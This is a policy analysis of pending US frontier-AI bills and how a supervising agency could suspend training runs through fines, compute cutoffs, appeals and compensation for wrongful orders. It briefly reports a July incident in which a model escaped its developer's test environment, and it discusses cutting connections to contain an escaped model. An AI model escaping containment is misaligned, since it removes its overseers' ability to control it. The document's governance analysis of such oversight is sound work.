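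The definitions have a second gap. A frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated" training, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example developer might therefore argue that no emergency order could apply to its run before day 58. A few words about planned compute would fix this. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a poor fit because training a model of the same ability takes less and less compute.

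Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published an outline of a new version on 19 November. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Her outline would displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, had not signed on. The full text was still unreleased on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte had told a conference that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing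 took place.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two conditions for coverage. Training must cost more than US$100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least US$500 million from it in the previous year. The example run meets the first condition but not the second, because a model still in training has earned nothing. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI admitted two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

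The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would regulate only the release of models. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first deploying it, for a 30-day review that officials could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Any law that makes a company wait for officials should include such a clause.

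According to Stan, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September.

All of these House bills lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In practice, a mandatory law needs either substantial Republican support or a president who changes his mind.

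### The argument over compulsion

The administration's first argument is about competition with China. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier version of the security order. He told reporters that the United States was leading and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. On this view, a mandatory process slows the companies that obey it while foreign rivals carry on. Agreements can also move faster than statutes. Nine weeks after its signing, the Accord had commitments with dates, while none of the bills above had reached the House floor.

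The administration applies the same reasoning to the states, and wants one national standard with a light burden. In February it told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier bill there. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill, written by a Republican, cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the state senate. Industry groups add that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small firms, a point Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made in a December debate (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This argument is weaker for rules that begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, because a small firm will not be paying for a training run that large.

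Legislators who want mandatory rules point to an incident in July, when a model broke out of its developer's test environment. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident should not "stay behind closed doors". She considers guardrails part of staying ahead of adversaries. Josh Gottheimer, who wrote the American AI Security Act, argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for harm before it acts. Voters seem receptive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote.

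Companies asking for rules, including Anthropic, have more commercial reasons. A rule that applies to every company removes the disadvantage of being the only one to pause. It may also replace a collection of state laws with a single federal law and burden smaller rivals more than the companies asking for it. Legislators should therefore welcome these companies' support but not let them choose the thresholds.

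Competition with China is a good argument against long waits for permission, but a weak one against advance notice, because filing a form 77 days before training starts takes no time out of the run. The security requirements slow some research, but they also keep model weights from the foreign intelligence services that worry the administration, and a lead is worth little if a rival can quickly copy it. The July breach supports rules on containment and incident reporting much better than it supports reviews before release, since it began in an internal test that used an unreleased OpenAI model.

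### Choosing the agency

Most drafts make Commerce the supervising agency, for decent reasons. BIS has long experience with confidential surveys. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which made voluntary agreements in May to examine several developers' models before release, according to EY. The case for Commerce is less convincing on independence. The department both promotes and polices American technology sales, and its secretary answers to a president who may want a particular company helped or punished.

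An intelligence agency would bring cleared staff, hacking expertise and a culture of keeping secrets. It might also know which foreign service was attacking the Ohio site. But under the June order, the director of the NSA both sets the classified test and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can then catch errors. The problem would be worse for training rules, because a developer can't build to a standard it isn't allowed to read and would struggle to contest a failed inspection in court.

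Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, already helps companies respond to break-ins, so it is well suited to receiving incident reports, but it is doubtful that it has enough staff. Gottheimer wants Congress to examine its staffing, and Senate appropriators have proposed more than US$60 million to fill critical positions. A new independent body, which several proposals include, would have the clearest mandate. But it would take years to build and would compete for the few engineers that existing agencies already cannot hire. Congress also may not be able to protect the new body's head from political pressure, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

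For a first law, a separate office inside Commerce looks best. The standards centre would write the technical controls, and a different team would enforce them. The NSA would have to warn developers of threats and could test a site's defences, but it would not decide whether a developer had broken the law. CISA would receive incident reports. Where Commerce lacked cleared engineers, it could use the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends for evaluating AI tests, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

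In the FRONTIER Act's version of this office, a new under secretary would write the rules and receive the reports. Its one weakness is that the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order over the under secretary's objection. The secretary should at least have to give the court the under secretary's written view.

### A ladder of responses

If the supervising agency can only send warning letters or shut down a training run, it will mostly send letters. It therefore needs intermediate sanctions, and it should be able to skip some of them when delay is dangerous. The dates and amounts below are suggestions for the example run.

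| Response | No notice by 15 February | Failed security audit on 14 June | Refusal to stop after an escape on 18 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information order | Explain within five working days | Hand over access records within a day | Duty officer explains by phone at once |
| Correction deadline | File by 1 March | Fix the fault by 21 June | Stop within an hour |
| Daily fine | US$50,000 from 2 March | US$4.8 million from 22 June | US$24 million from the end of the hour |
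| Suspension of compute | Provider withholds the cluster on 3 May | Judge can order it from 22 June | Provider cuts the outside connection at once and pauses the cluster after an hour |

Developers often file late through carelessness, and one that files on 26 February has harmed nobody. If it still had not filed by 3 May, its fines would total US$3.1 million, about 2% of the cost of the run. By then the missing cluster would worry the developer more than the fines, because idle chips cost US$2.4 million a day.

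Suppose the June audit finds that 60 people can copy the weights, three times as many as RAND recommends. The developer could correct that in a week without stopping the run, but a fine will only compel it to do so if the fine exceeds what it saves by not complying. The ordinary maximum in the FRONTIER Act is US$1 million per violation per day, less than half the cost of leaving the cluster idle for a day, so a developer whose only remedy was to pause might reasonably pay the fine and keep training. The bill's fine for failing to register is only US$10,000 a day. Fines set at twice the cluster's daily cost would remove the incentive to pay and continue, and would grow with the size of the run. The Kill Switch Act's fine of US$20 million a day for defying an emergency order is nearer the right scale for the July case.

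Even so, a rich company may treat any fine as a cost of doing business, so the authority also needs power over the compute. The order should go first to the developer. If the developer refuses, the provider must act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders bind anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert" with the developer, which might include a provider that keeps the cluster running. The law should state the provider's duty explicitly so that providers don't have to guess.

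The order should also apply to the model at any provider, because the developer could otherwise move a saved copy to another one. The FRONTIER Act handles this well. Its orders extend to modified versions of the suspended model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise.

### Appeals and wrongful suspension

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without advance warning if time were too short. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order could last 45 days, and no court could review it until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Over those 45 days, idle chips would cost the example developer US$108 million,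 nearly two-thirds of the price of the run.

That is too long to leave a mistake uncorrected. A better rule would let the authority suspend a run at once in an emergency, but the order would lapse unless the authority persuaded a judge within 72 hours, in a closed hearing if the evidence is secret. The judge would need technical help and might still get it wrong, so the suspension should expire after a few weeks unless the authority proves its case again. Fines can take longer. The developer would pay after losing its appeal, and the daily amount would keep adding up in the meantime unless a court paused it.

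The damage depends heavily on how the provider carries out the order. The provider should have the developer's software save the current weights, then pause the jobs and leave the encrypted storage alone. A run that saves its weights every hour would lose at most an hour's work, or about US$100,000, on top of the delay. If a model escapes, cutting the outside connection may be enough while people investigate.

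If a judge later finds that the authority had no reasonable basis for the order, the government should pay the rent for the idle chips. Federal law generally shields the government from damages for discretionary decisions, so the statute would have to create a right to this payment. Compensation could make officials timid, which is a reason to limit it to rent and to orders without a reasonable basis. The provider should owe nothing for obeying an order that turns out to be wrong.

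The provider's other customers also need protection. An SL3 cluster has its own machines, so pausing it should not stop anyone else's work if the order names only the cluster, not the developer's whole account. Many developers also serve the public from the same provider, and a hospital may depend on one of their older models. SB 1047 would have required operators to be able to shut down such a customer completely, but a problem with one training run would not usually justify going that far.

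The example site draws about 70 megawatts, and dropping that load all at once could disturb the building's power supply, so the provider should reduce it in stages unless a delay of minutes would matter. The June export order showed that a narrow instruction can have wide effects when a company cannot obey it narrowly. Before signing an order, except in an emergency, the authority should therefore ask the developer and the provider who else would lose service. The provider can practise working this out during the stop drills.
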